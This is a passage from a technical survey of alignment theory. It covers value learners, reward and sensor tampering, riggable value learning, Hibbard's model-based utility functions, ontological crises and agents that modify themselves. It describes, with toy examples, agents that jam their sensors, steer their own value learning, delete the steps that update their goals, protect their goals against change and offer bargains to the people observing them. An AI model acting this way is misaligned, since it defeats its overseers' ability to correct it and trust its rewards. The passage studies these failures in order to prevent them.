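The rule is too weak, as Armstrong, Leike, Orseau and Legg (2020) show with an example in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. A coin toss decides whether an agent will play chess as white or as black, and the agent will be rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can flip a switch that reverses the reward, so that it is rewarded if its own side loses. With or without the switch, there is a 50% chance that its goal will be a win for white, so the agent satisfies the rule. It still flips the switch, because losing at chess is much easier than winning.

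Armstrong had already found a similar loophole in 2015, and closed it by requiring the rule to hold given any fact f:

E[P(u | f, a)] = P(u | f)

In the chess example, let f be the fact that the coin puts the agent on the white side. Given f, the probability that a win for white is the right goal is 1 without the switch and 0 with it. The action changes this probability, so it violates the stronger condition, which exposes the manipulation. Armstrong did not know how to build an agent that meets this condition, and he worried that the condition might be too strict to be useful.

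He therefore offered a cruder design, an agent that is indifferent to having its values changed. Suppose the agent expects a utility of 10 if it keeps its present goal and 4 after a change to a new one. At the moment of the change, the design adds a constant 10 − 4 = 6 to the agent's utility. The agent expects 10 either way, so it has no reason to cause the change or prevent it. However, it gives no weight to the new goal before the change, so it would destroy any prospect of achieving that goal for a tiny gain in the old one.

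### Putting the right answer out of reach

The 2020 paper also explains what an agent's learning rule would have to look like for manipulation to be impossible. The right utility function must depend only on facts about the environment, and the agent must learn about values by learning those facts. If μ is a possible environment, then

P(u | h) = Σ P(u | μ) · P(μ | h), summed over all μ

The agent's actions affect how much it learns about the environment μ, but not which utility function u goes with μ. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process uninfluenceable. They call a process riggable if the agent can push the expected result in one direction, and they show that riggable learning can lead to plainly foolish behaviour.

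Their example is a child who asks a parent which career to follow and accepts the answer as final. Being a banker gives a reward of 10 and being a doctor gives 1. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". Asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because that gives 10 − 1 = 9 instead of 1, although asking the father would have been better by the standards of either career. They prove that every riggable process can be made to produce this kind of waste by relabelling the possible reward functions.

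They then trained agents on a small grid with money in one square and a stethoscope in another. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent learned not to ask either of them. Without an answer, its rule left each career at 50%, so it walked straight to the money and credited itself with half of the reward of 10, minus 0.1 for the step. Its real score was −0.1, because the right career was doctor and it never fetched the stethoscope.

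They propose defining the right answer in terms of something the agent can't influence. If an agent's goal is whatever somebody will write in an envelope an hour from now, the agent can write it itself, but if the goal is what somebody wrote there an hour ago, the agent has to find out what that was. The goal can even be what the person would have written an hour from now if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent could still forge a message, but the forgery would be no evidence of what the person would have written. *Value learners & wireheading* similarly suggests a value learner whose model of how its values change leaves out its own influence, and admits that this looks like "a sort of weird doublethink".

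This remedy requires designers to settle a great deal in advance, because Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. The designers must also define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine. Dewey's agent was attractive because its designers didn't have to get everything right at the start. The designers of an uninfluenceable value learner still don't have to supply a complete utility function, but they do have to specify completely and correctly where the agent should look for one. If people later discover a mistake in that specification, they may have no way to correct it.

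Even a machine with good motives can interfere with evidence. In an assistance game, a person and a machine share a reward function that only the person knows, so the machine has good reason to learn it. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) finds that such a machine may still need to interfere with what the person observes, because doing so can communicate something that only the machine knows. For example, an assistant that can't speak might cover one of two boxes to show that the person should open the other. A ban on all interference would therefore rule out some helpful behaviour, but an observer might find it hard to tell helpful interference from the rest.

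### Reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, tried to keep the convenience of rewards, which people can give without writing down what they want. Their agent treats a reward as evidence about the right utility function. A judge observes the state of the world and issues a reward equal to that state's true utility, but a tampered sensor may alter the reward before the agent sees it.

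The agent has two ways of predicting its reward. The first is B(r | s), the probability that it will see the reward r in state s, which includes the condition of its sensor. The second uses its beliefs about values. If C(u) is the probability that u is the right utility function, then C(r | s) is the total probability of the utility functions that assign r to s. The two predictions agree while the sensor works. If the agent jams the sensor so that it always reads 1, B(1 | s) is 1, but C(1 | s) is still the probability that the state deserves a 1, which may be lower.

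Without a further restriction, this agent is no safer than an ordinary reward maximiser. Suppose it is playing chess and can either keep the position level or lose. It assigns a probability of 2/3 to the normal rule, under which a loss is worth −1, and 1/3 to a perverse rule, under which a loss is worth 1. A level position is worth 0 under both. The agent's best plan is to lose on purpose and jam its sensor at 1. A loss is worth 1 only under the perverse rule, so the agent will take the reward as proof that this rule is right and then value its defeat at 1.

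In general, once the agent has seen a reward r in state s, only the candidate utility functions with u(s) = r remain, so it always values that state at exactly the reward it saw.

Everitt and Hutter's solution is to let the agent consider only actions for which the two predictions match:

B(r | s) = C(r | s), for every reward r and every state s the action may lead to

Jamming the sensor fails this test because, after a loss, B assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1, while C assigns it probability 1/3. Losing without jamming the sensor passes, but it has an expected value of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers to keep the position level.

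Everitt and Hutter prove that under this restriction the value of an action reduces to

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s), summed over all states s and utility functions u

The reward r no longer appears in the formula. The proof works because matching predictions guarantee a version of Armstrong's first rule, so the agent can't expect any permitted action to shift its values. It still learns from the rewards it receives. They compare this with looking in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change your opinion about whether there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should.

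An agent built to maximise this shorter formula would never learn if C(u) stayed fixed. If C(u) changed after each reward, the agent would judge its future by its present values and try to avoid learning, like Armstrong's agent in the first row of the table.

The restriction is appealing because nobody has to list the actions that count as wireheading or inspect the agent's memory for signs of it. It also covers more than broken sensors. If the agent predicts that threatening the judge will produce a reward of 1 whatever the state of the board, the two predictions disagree, so the threat fails the test.

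Everitt and Hutter summarise the options roughly as follows.

| Agent | Easy for people to control | Avoids wireheading | What the designers must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser | Yes | No | Nothing beyond the reward |
| Utility maximiser | No | Yes | A utility function over states of the world |
| Dewey's value learner | Depends | Depends | The probability of each utility function given the evidence |
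| Restricted value reinforcement learner | Yes | Yes | A prior over utility functions that matches the agent's reward predictions |

The last entry in the table, the prior, takes some work to obtain. One suggested method is to run the agent in a few situations where its sensor is known to be sound, then work backwards from its reward predictions to a prior. In a toy model with 10 candidate utility functions and 7 possible rewards, two well-chosen situations were enough to recover the prior. The reward maximiser in this model always picked a state with a tampered sensor that showed the maximum reward of 3. The restricted agent recovered the prior accurately, and under most settings it could only choose actions that did not tamper with the sensor.

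The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, a much simpler case than AIXI. A real agent's two predictions would also almost never match exactly, so a test that required an exact match might forbid every action. A practical test would need to tolerate some mismatch, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how much it could tolerate before the result no longer holds.

A more basic difficulty is that one possible candidate is a utility function that equals whatever the sensor shows. It matches every reward the agent could receive, tampered or not, so no evidence can refute it, much as no experiment could rule out the camera hypothesis of Cohen, Hutter and Osborne. An agent that gives this function much weight has a direct reason to jam the sensor. The designers can exclude such functions by allowing only those that depend on the world outside the sensor, but then they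 need a way to identify that world within the agent's own model, which is the problem Hibbard worked on.

In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) went on to consider agents that act over many steps, and discussed at length reward functions learned through interaction. A year later, they replaced that report with their work on reward tampering.

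### Utility functions for AIXI itself

Dewey used AIXI's framework but with a fixed final step. It was much less clear whether AIXI could pursue an arbitrary utility function over an endless history. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) shows that it can if the function is continuous, meaning that two histories that agree for long enough must have nearly equal utilities.

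Without some condition like this, there may be no best plan. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t gives a utility of 1 − 1/t, while never pressing it gives 0. Pressing one step later is always slightly better, so no plan is best. This utility function isn't continuous, because after the agent has waited a million steps, the final utility could still be 0 or almost 1.

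A value learner with a fixed final step meets the condition because nothing after that step affects its utility. One that runs forever may not meet it. If its designers let people replace its goal at any time, and the new goal applies to the whole history, then no finite part of that history determines the agent's utility, even approximately. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that such an agent has a best plan.

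Wyeth and Hutter also had to deal with programs in the universal prior that print observations for a while and then stop. Because of these programs, the probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1, say 0.5 for one observation and 0.4 for another. Researchers have usually read the missing 0.1 as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter think it is just as natural to read it as total ignorance of what happens next. They explore a cautious rule in which the agent assumes the worst continuation its utility function allows.

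The two readings can lead to opposite decisions. In one of their examples, an agent chooses at every step between a safe action with a reward of 1 and a risky action with a reward of 2 but a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The first step's reward is multiplied by 1/2, and the multiplier halves at each later step. Always choosing the safe action is therefore worth 1. If silence means death, always taking the risk is worth 2/3, so the agent chooses the safe action. If silence means ignorance, the agent assumes the worst rewards possible in this world, which are 1 at every step from then on. That adds another 2/3, bringing the risky plan to 4/3, so the agent takes the risk. The rule is meant to be pessimistic, but it makes the agent reckless because the worst outcome in its utility function is still better than death.

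The two readings agree for ordinary reward maximisers if 0 is a possible reward and no reward is negative. For other utility functions, the designers have to decide what value to give a history that breaks off, which Dewey did not need to do.

AIXI Labs, a safety organisation announced in July 2026, plans to use the theory to strengthen the case that superintelligence is dangerous and to develop countermeasures. Wyeth writes in *AIXI with general utility functions*, his summary of the paper, that any application of his result to safety would come much later, and that he doesn't expect a safe and useful utility function to be easy to write down.

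## Utility defined over a learned model of the world

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard addressed the delusion box by making utility depend on the world itself, so that a cleaning robot would value a clean room rather than a picture of one. An agent has no direct access to the room, so in his design it infers a model of the world from its history and computes utility from the state of that model.

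Hibbard got the idea from observing his own mind. While he was writing, his dogs were out of sight, but he was confident they were in the kitchen, and because he couldn't hear them, he believed they were resting. He cared about their happiness and judged it from his mental picture of the house. Somebody who cares about dogs in this way has a reason to avoid delusions, because delusions would make it harder to look after them.

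### From history to model to utility

The agent's model is the program that best explains its history:

λ(h) = the program q with the highest P(h | q) · ρ(q)

These programs can make random choices. P(h | q) is the probability that q would produce the observations in h, given the agent's actions, and ρ(q) is the prior, 2^−|q|. Suppose the agent has observed 1, 0, 1. A program that prints 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 produces this sequence with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A second program that always prints 1, 0, 1 produces it with probability 1. If the second program is three bits longer, its prior is only an eighth as large, so the product of P(h | q) and ρ(q) is higher for the first program, by a ratio of 0.128 to 0.125.

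AIXI would keep both programs and weight them, whereas Hibbard's agent keeps only the more probable one. Hibbard argued that one program with built-in randomness describes a random world more simply than a large collection of deterministic programs does. However, his agent ignores the less probable program even when the two are nearly tied.

The utility of a history is then an average over everything that may have happened inside the model:

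u(h) = Σ P(z | h, λ(h)) · u(h, z), summed over all z

Here z is a possible history of the model's internal states, including those the agent never observed, and u(h, z) is the utility if z occurred. Suppose a clean floor is worth 1 and a dirty one 0. If the robot's model gives a probability of 0.9 that the floor is clean, the robot's utility is 0.9. Looking at a picture of a clean floor does not raise this figure, because the history includes the robot's actions, so the model takes into account that the robot put the picture there. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent could not make this correction, because its utility depended only on observations.

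The agent's goal is defined in terms of its learned model, so it needs a good model before the goal is meaningful. Hibbard therefore gave the agent a temporary utility function that makes it explore until some step M, when it switches to its permanent one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* suggests that Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking utility could be used as the temporary function.

In the journal paper, Hibbard wrote that nobody knew an algorithm for finding the best program, but he found one later in 2012. He pointed out in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* that a program that merely lists the observations explains them with certainty. If that list is n bits long, any longer program has a smaller prior and cannot explain the history better, so it must score lower. The agent therefore needs to check only programs of up to n bits. This makes the model computable, unlike AIXI's prior,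 but a history of 1,000 bits would leave more than 2^1000 programs to check.

### Matching a variable the agent cannot see

Hibbard's main example is a tiny world with three variables, s, r and v, each either 1 or 0. They change at every step by these rules:

sₜ = rₜ₋₁ xor vₜ₋₁ with probability 0.99, and the opposite value with probability 0.01

rₜ = sₜ₋₁

vₜ = rₜ₋₁

Xor gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The agent observes s and v but never r. At each step it chooses a value for an action variable a, and its utility is 1 if a equals r and 0 otherwise. It also has a switch that works as a delusion box. While the switch is on, the agent chooses the values of its two observations and cannot see s or v.

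The designers can't mention r in the utility function, because the agent has not yet learned a model that contains it. Instead, they write that a should equal the environment variable that the agent does not observe. Once the agent has a model, it has to find the variable that fits this description.

Unless a random flip occurs, the world either stays at all zeros or repeats this cycle:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
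|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s (observed) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| r (hidden) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| v (observed) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent can infer from this cycle that a hidden variable exists. Two variables have only four combinations, too few to track a cycle of seven. If the agent turns the switch on for a few steps and then off, the cycle usually resumes in the right place, so the position in the cycle must be stored somewhere other than in the agent's observations. Hibbard wrote a short program to test 1,458 candidate versions of the rules, and only the true rules reproduced the cycle. He did not prove that the agent must learn them. For instance, the random flips might happen to coincide with some action and mislead it, but he argued that this was very unlikely with enough training.

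With the switch off, the agent can always match r, because r is a copy of the previous s, which the agent has just seen. Its expected utility is therefore 1 at every step. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* gives its accuracy as 0.99, but that figure doesn't follow from the rules.

Suppose the agent sees everything up to step 0 and turns the switch on from step 1. It can still use the rules to work out what r should be, but it can no longer see whether s has flipped.

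| Step with the switch on | Unseen flips that could spoil the guess | Probability of matching r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.9802 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.9706 |

At step 1, r is a copy of the last s the agent saw. At steps 2 and 3, r is a copy of an s that the agent had to calculate, which has a 1% chance of having flipped. By step 4, the calculation depends on two values of s that the agent did not see. The agent's guess is right if neither flipped or if both did, because two errors cancel, so the probability is 0.99² + 0.01² = 0.9802. With k possible flips, the probability is (1 + 0.98^k)/2. It falls to about 0.66 by the hundredth step and keeps approaching 0.5.

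Over the five steps in the table, the agent expects a total of about 4.93 with the switch on and 5 with it off. Turning it on for even a single step lowers the expected total by 0.01 and gains nothing, so the agent leaves it off. If observing used up a resource, such as a camera's power, the agent might sometimes stop observing to save it. This would not be delusion, because the agent would still be trying to match the real r.

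### Predicting a variable the agent can fake

The example is rather easy because r is hidden, so the agent could not have faked an observation of it. Hibbard's other example is a better test. The agent observes a single variable s and has to predict its next value. The variable takes a new random value every fourth step and otherwise stays the same. The agent can be certain of three predictions in four and has an even chance on the other, so its average utility is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875.

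The agent again has a switch that lets it write its own observation, and now it could gain by cheating, by predicting a 1 and then showing itself a 1. It can also discover that the observation differs from s. If it overwrites the observation for a step or two and then stops, the old value comes back, so something else must have stored it.

| What the prediction has to match | Average utility with the switch off | Average utility with the switch on |
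|---|---|---|
| The observation | 0.875 | 1 |
| The variable s in the agent's model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

An agent with observation-based utility turns the switch on and has perfect success forever. Hibbard's agent leaves the switch off because turning it on would reduce its accuracy to that of a coin toss.

### What Hibbard conceded

Hibbard listed as a limitation that he had shown this by examples and had not proved it for any broad class of agents. His general reason was that an agent whose goal concerns the world does better if it knows the state of the world more accurately, which requires it to keep observing. This is plausible, since free information cannot lower the expected utility of an agent that uses it well, although it may not raise it either.

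Hibbard acknowledged that observation is worth nothing to an agent that fully understands a deterministic world. If s never flipped at random, every probability in the table of blind steps would be 1, and the agent would not care whether the switch was on. He replied that our universe is random, so no agent will ever predict it perfectly. Even if an agent did stop looking because its model was perfect, it would still pursue its goal correctly. The danger is an agent that wrongly believes its model is perfect, because it won't discover the mistake once it stops looking.

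The most important limitation is that the descriptions in the utility function, which Hibbard called specifications, must each match something in the learned model but may match nothing or several things. Hibbard therefore said that the method would not work in an arbitrary environment. He expected it to work for machines in the physical world, which designers know contains people, buildings and businesses. A designer could write "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", and identify John Smith by his name, address, photographs and recordings. Hibbard assumed that a matching algorithm existed and did not discuss how it would work.

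In an April 2013 note, Hibbard conceded that the agent also needs an accurate model, but argued that a bad model causes much simpler failures than wireheading. For example, if he mistook a pistol on the table for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself in the head while trying to dry his hair. But some model errors are less obvious, and a mistake about which man is John Smith could go unnoticed for years.

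### When the model changes

A goal specified in terms of one model of the world may not fit the agent's next model. Peter de Blanc, at the Singularity Institute, described this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). In his example, an agent that knows only classical physics has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers defined in terms of the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model, which may not include atoms at all, and can no longer tell which states are good. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is an agent's model of what exists.

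AIXI avoids the crisis because its goal refers only to the reward it observes, and it goes on observing rewards whatever it believes about physics. De Blanc did not want to rely on a reward that the agent might manipulate, so he proposed to translate the old utility function instead. If U is the utility function for the old model and x is a state of the new one, the agent uses

U′(x) = U(φ(x))

where φ matches each new state to an old one, or to several old ones with different probabilities. The agent also needs a map in the opposite direction. It chooses the pair so that each model imitates the other as closely as possible. To predict the result of an action, it should make little difference whether the agent uses the new model directly or translates into the old model, predicts there and translates back. The two models should also lead it to expect the same observations.

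De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. The agent can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program searched for the best maps from random starting points. After ten runs, its best result matched the new places 1, 2, 4 and 5 to the old places 1, 2, 3 and 4, and split the new middle place about evenly between old places 2 and 3. The translated goal assigns a utility of 1 to the new right end and 0 to everywhere else, as common sense suggests.

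This goal was easy to translate because the agent could see the right end. If its goal had been to stand in old place 3, the same map would make new place 4 worth 1 and the middle place worth about 0.5.

Hibbard's agent would instead apply the designers' original words to the new model, so "the right end" would refer to place 5 without any map. The result for the other goal depends on its wording. "The third place from the left" is now the middle of the corridor, while "the place next to the right end" is place 4. Both descriptions fitted the same place in the old corridor, so the designers would have had no reason to consider which one they meant.

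Good wording may preserve more of the designers' purpose than comparing two models would. De Blanc called his own method ad hoc, and it was too slow for large models. But Hibbard assumed that an algorithm could match the designers' words to the learned model, and that matching is still the hard part of de Blanc's problem. If the designers wrote about atoms and the new model has none, Hibbard expected the agent to either fail or keep learning until it found a match, and neither is reassuring in a powerful machine.

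*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* comes closest to an answer. It treats the utility function as a procedure that the agent applies to its latest model and repeats as the model improves. This keeps the goal up to date, but it can give the agent a motive to stop the updates. Suppose the agent has matched "John Smith" to the wrong man, and an update would lead it to help the right one. Helping the right man would score lower under its current utility function, so the agent has a reason to delete the updating step from its program. Hibbard called this an inconsistency between the agent's utility function and that function's definition, and he counted Armstrong's motivated value selection as a case of this.

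### A goal about the world that rewards delusion

In an appendix to their paper on value reinforcement learning, Everitt and Hutter examined which feature of a utility function prevents self-delusion. They divided the state of the world into the condition of the agent's sensor, d, and everything else, which they called the inner state. If utility depends only on the inner state, the value of an action is

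V(a) = Σ B(i | a) · u(i), summed over all inner states i

where B(i | a) is the probability that action a leads to i. The sensor has dropped out of the formula, so the agent gains nothing by tampering with it.

But the sensor is also part of the world, so a utility function over states of the world can refer to it. Everitt and Hutter's counterexample is the function that could also mislead their value learner, because it equals whatever the sensor shows:

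u(s) = d(u′(s))

Here u′(s) is the correct score for state s, and d(u′(s)) is that score after it passes through the sensor. If a chess-playing agent has lost, for which the correct score is −1, but has jammed its sensor so that it always reads 1, its utility is 1. Even with a perfect model of the world, in which it has lost and its sensor is jammed, the agent does best by jamming the sensor. Basing utility on a model therefore doesn't prevent wireheading if the utility function refers to the wrong part of the model.

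According to Everitt and Hutter, Hibbard told them privately that his model-based utility functions were "different in spirit" from utility functions over inner states. They answered that a similar argument against wireheading seemed to apply to both. Hibbard had a point, because his functions begin as descriptions that the agent must match to a model it has yet to learn, whereas theirs start from a known list of states. But his prediction example shows why their condition matters. Its specification refers to the environment variable that the agent observes, which Hibbard intended to match s. If the matching algorithm instead chose the observation, which is also a variable in the model, the agent would turn on the switch and achieve perfect success.

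Everitt and Hutter also considered utility functions in which the sensor's condition can change the utility of any state by at most a small amount, ε, so the agent can gain little by tampering with it. They suggested dividing the description of the world into many small patches and adding up their utilities, so that the few patches describing the sensor would hardly affect the total. With 1,000 patches worth up to 1 each and a sensor that occupies three of them, tampering could change the total by at most 3. That is little compared with 1,000, but an agent that could improve only two patches without tampering might still prefer to tamper.

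Somebody still has to write such a utility function by hand. Everitt and Hutter thought this might be very hard if the agent's model is a neural network whose internal states its designers can't read.

### Asking simulated people

Hibbard took up the goal of serving human values in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, but he did not think people could write their values down. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment in which men chose the more attractive of two photographs of women. The researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph, and many of the men happily explained why they had chosen it. Translation software had improved when programmers stopped relying on linguists' rules and had it learn from large samples of real language, and Hibbard thought machines might learn values in the same way.

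A machine has to be powerful to learn human values accurately, but a powerful machine is safe only if it already has those values. Hibbard's solution to this problem was to build two agents. One only observes people and reports the best model of what it has seen. It scores a model q by P(h | q) · ρ(q), the probability of the observed history h given the model, multiplied by the model's prior probability. This score depends entirely on the past, so nothing the agent does to the world could improve it. Hibbard proved that the agent would therefore report its model accurately and do nothing else.

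A good model has to include the effects of an agent's actions, but this agent must not act. Hibbard wanted many other AI systems to act in its place by talking to people while it watched. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, each of these systems talks to only one person, so that none learns enough about society to be dangerous. This is the weakest part of the plan. The method for making AI safe can't begin until many safe, human-level AI systems exist, and anyone who could build them would already have solved much of the problem.

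The other agent acts, and uses the finished model to judge its plans. The model includes a simulation of each person. The agent asks the simulated people to rate every future that a plan might lead to on a scale from 0 to 1.

Hibbard saw that the agent's choices depend on whether it consults people's present or future selves. Suppose one plan gives a woman useful help, and another alters her brain so that she is content with anything. She would rate her life at 0.7 after the help and at 1 after the operation, so an agent that consults her future self will operate. Today she might rate the life with help at 0.7 and the life after the operation at 0.05, and an agent that uses these ratings will help her. Hibbard therefore had the agent show each possible future to simulations of people as they are now. This removes the motive to modify people that he had found in his 2001 proposal. The agent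 also has no motive to create new people who are easy to please, because it consults only people on a list drawn up when it starts.

The utility of a future is the average over everyone on the list:

u = Σ f(rating) / (number of people)

The function f rises more steeply for low ratings than for high ones. If f(x) = (3x − x²)/2, raising someone's rating from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.135 to the sum, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.065. The agent therefore has more reason to help the worst off, but it doesn't ignore everyone else, which it might do if it maximised only the lowest rating.

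Hibbard admitted that a simulated person looks at a future but does not live in it, that human values don't meet the mathematical conditions for a utility function, and that he had no proof that the agent would avoid all unintended behaviour. However, he was confident that no unintended action of the agent would cause human extinction, because every sane person gives extinction a rating close to zero.

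That conclusion is too strong, even if the model is perfect. The agent maximises expected utility, so it will accept some risk of a terrible outcome for a large enough benefit. Suppose a cautious plan leads to a future worth 0.8. A bold plan has a 95% chance of a future worth 0.9 and a 5% chance of extinction, worth 0.01. The bold plan has an expected utility of 0.8555, so the agent chooses it. To prevent this, people would have to rate ordinary futures so close together that the differences between them were far smaller than the gap between those futures and extinction. A person asked for a number from 0 to 1 has no particular reason to do that.

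### Looking at the future in advance

Hibbard's companion paper, *Decision Support for Safe AI Design*, proposes that designers examine the future an agent would choose before building the agent. They would run the proposed agent in a learned simulation of the world and explore the results. Hibbard had helped create Vis5D, a program scientists used to explore simulated weather, and wanted a similar tool that would also calculate statistics on people's future health and wealth. The simulation would show the world the agent expected to bring about, so that designers could see whether they would want to live there. It did not have to predict the future correctly to do this.

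Even a simulated agent might influence the people who study it, for example by leaving a message offering to work for them in the real world if they changed the simulation in its favour. Hibbard tried to remove this motive by setting utility to zero after the simulation's final step and letting nobody look until the run had finished, so that the agent would have nothing to gain by the time anyone read the offer. He did not claim to have settled the matter, and he thought the greatest risk was that users would be tempted to let the agent act in the real world on their behalf.

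### Keeping up with people's values

An agent that always consulted the people of its starting date would eventually serve outdated values. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard compared this to running today's world by the prejudices of past centuries. The book therefore gives the utility function three arguments:

u(hₘ, hₓ, h′)

The agent learns its model from the history hₘ. The people whose opinions count are those living at the date set by the history hₓ, and they judge the future h′. The agent moves hₓ forward as time passes, but it must never judge a plan by the opinions that the plan would produce.

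These updates bring back the agent's motive to delete the updating step, because a future in which it serves different values will usually look worse by today's values. Hibbard's remedy was what he called a self-modeling agent. It looks back at its earlier actions and calculates how well things went after each one, by the values that people held just before the action. It then learns to predict this score for new actions, instead of planning ahead with today's utility function. Since people's values were changing throughout the record, the agent learns to predict scores from a changing standard, and the updates no longer conflict with what it is maximising. In MIRI's *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, an interview about the book, he compared this agent to DeepMind's Atari player, which learned to predict its game score from the screen without a model of the game designed by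 engineers.

An agent that learns from such a record might also learn that changing people leads to good scores later. Hibbard added a test to prevent this. For each past action, the agent compares two ratings of the same events:

δ = (rating by people at a later time) − (rating by people just before the action)

In the strictest version, the action scores zero if δ is above zero at any later time. One looser version uses the average of δ, and another uses its trend.

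An operation that made people content with anything would fail the test, but so would good teaching. Suppose the agent teaches a town to read. Before the lessons, the townspeople would have rated the years that followed at 0.6, and afterwards they rate the same years at 0.7 because they have come to love books. The difference of 0.1 gives the teaching a score of zero, as it would the operation, and if the difference lasts, the teaching fails the looser versions too. The formula compares only the ratings before and after, so the agent would lose credit even if the townspeople had learned to read without its help. Hibbard hoped that machines would give people better education, and he expected this to change what they valued.

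## Self-modification and survival

An agent that can edit its own program could delete the step that keeps its goal up to date, as Hibbard's agent had reason to do, or replace its goal with an easier one. Between 2007 and 2012, several researchers argued that a rational agent would not change its goal, while Orseau and Ring described an offer that would lead most agents to destroy their own ability to choose.

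### Why an agent might keep its goals

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can rewrite even its utility function, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase utility as measured by its present function. Suppose a cleaning robot of this kind considers adopting a new goal, looking at pictures of clean floors. With that goal it would stop cleaning and the real floors would get dirtier, which is a loss by its present goal. The robot could not prove that the change was an improvement, so it would keep its present goal.

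In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro gave a similar reason for expecting AI systems to protect their goals: a future self that shares the system's current goal is more likely to achieve it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) traces the argument back at least to Schmidhuber and Omohundro.

Orseau liked the Gödel machine but told Muehlhauser that its definition was not precise enough to show whether it would work. He also thought that searching for proofs would be far too slow. Levin search, an older method, tries one program after another until one prints the desired output, which already takes exponential time. The Gödel machine must also search for a proof about each candidate, which Orseau very roughly described as double-exponential. For a problem of size 20, exponential time means 2^20 steps, about a million, while double-exponential time means 2^(2^20) steps, a number with more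 than 300,000 digits.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, studied agents that modify themselves only if they can prove that the change is safe in a certain sense. They expected such an agent to change itself regularly but leave most of its design intact, and showed that it could justify minor changes under certain assumptions about the outside world.

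Hibbard had a more specific worry. His model-based utility functions were supposed to prevent self-delusion, but an agent might rewrite its utility function and then delude itself. To examine this, he let each policy π choose both an action and the policy that makes the next choice:

π(h) = ⟨a′, π′⟩

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ · v(π′, ha′)

v(π, ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · v(π, hao)

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The agent chooses the action and successor with the highest value. The same u applies at every step, whichever policy is being followed, so every possible successor is judged by the agent's original goal.

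Hibbard proved that this agent never hands over to a different policy, on three assumptions:

- The discount γ stays constant. Otherwise the agent might disagree with its future self about how to weigh two later days, and so have a reason to tie its future self's hands.
- The environment can neither read nor change the agent's program.
- The agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement.

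The proof is by contradiction. A strictly better policy would have to make a better choice than the old one at some later point. But the old policy would already make the best choice at that point, by the same formula, so no strictly better policy exists.

This seems to imply that the agent would never improve its predictions either, because a more accurate ρ has no higher value when the agent calculates it with its present ρ. Hibbard answered that an agent improves its predictions by looking back at its history, and his framework already includes that kind of learning.

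The proposition holds for any utility function, so it applies to bad goals as well as good ones. For example, a robot that values pictures of clean floors would keep that goal.

### The Simpleton Gambit

In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, published a year before Hibbard's proposition, Orseau and Ring (2011) considered an environment that can read the agent's program but not change it. Such an environment can base rewards on the agent's program as well as its actions. In their Simpleton Gambit, the environment offers the agent a very high reward for turning itself into a simpleton, a program that always takes the same action.

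According to the *Simpleton Gambit* entry in the reference pages of the forum LessWrong, a utility maximiser would accept the gambit because no other action gives it as much utility, but accepting by mistake would be very harmful, since the agent could do nothing about it afterwards.

Suppose a reinforcement learner plans 1,000 steps ahead and expects a reward of 0.6 at each step, or 600 in total. The environment offers it a reward of 1 at every step for becoming a simpleton, but the simpleton gets nothing if the offer is false. If the offer has probability p of being genuine, the expected total from accepting is 1,000p, so the agent accepts when p is above 0.6. The rewards could stop after the thousandth step without changing this decision, because the agent gives later steps no weight. By then it would be a simpleton, unable to make a new plan.

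The definitions of the other agents suggest how each would respond. The goal-seeker would agree to become a simpleton if the environment would then bring about its goal sooner. The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from fake observations, but it would accept if the environment offered real ones in return, since a program that always takes the same action can still receive a lot of information. The prediction-seeker's response is less clear, because a simpleton may no longer make predictions. An agent that valued only its own code would refuse whatever the environment offered.

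The gambit doesn't contradict Hibbard's proposition, which assumes that the environment cannot read the program. The Gödel machine's safeguard wouldn't stop it from accepting either, because if it could prove that the offer was genuine, it would have the kind of proof it needs to rewrite itself. These agents accept only because their present utility function favours the result, so they give up their ability to choose without giving up their goals.

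### An environment that can overwrite the agent

In their paper on the delusion box, Ring and Orseau also let the environment change the agent's program. The program is stored in the environment, and an infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs it. An action now has three parts, ⟨d, aᵉ, c′⟩, where d is still the program for the delusion box, aᵉ is the ordinary action, and c′ is the program the agent wants to run next. The environment returns an observation and the program c that will actually run. If c differs from c′, something has overwritten the agent.

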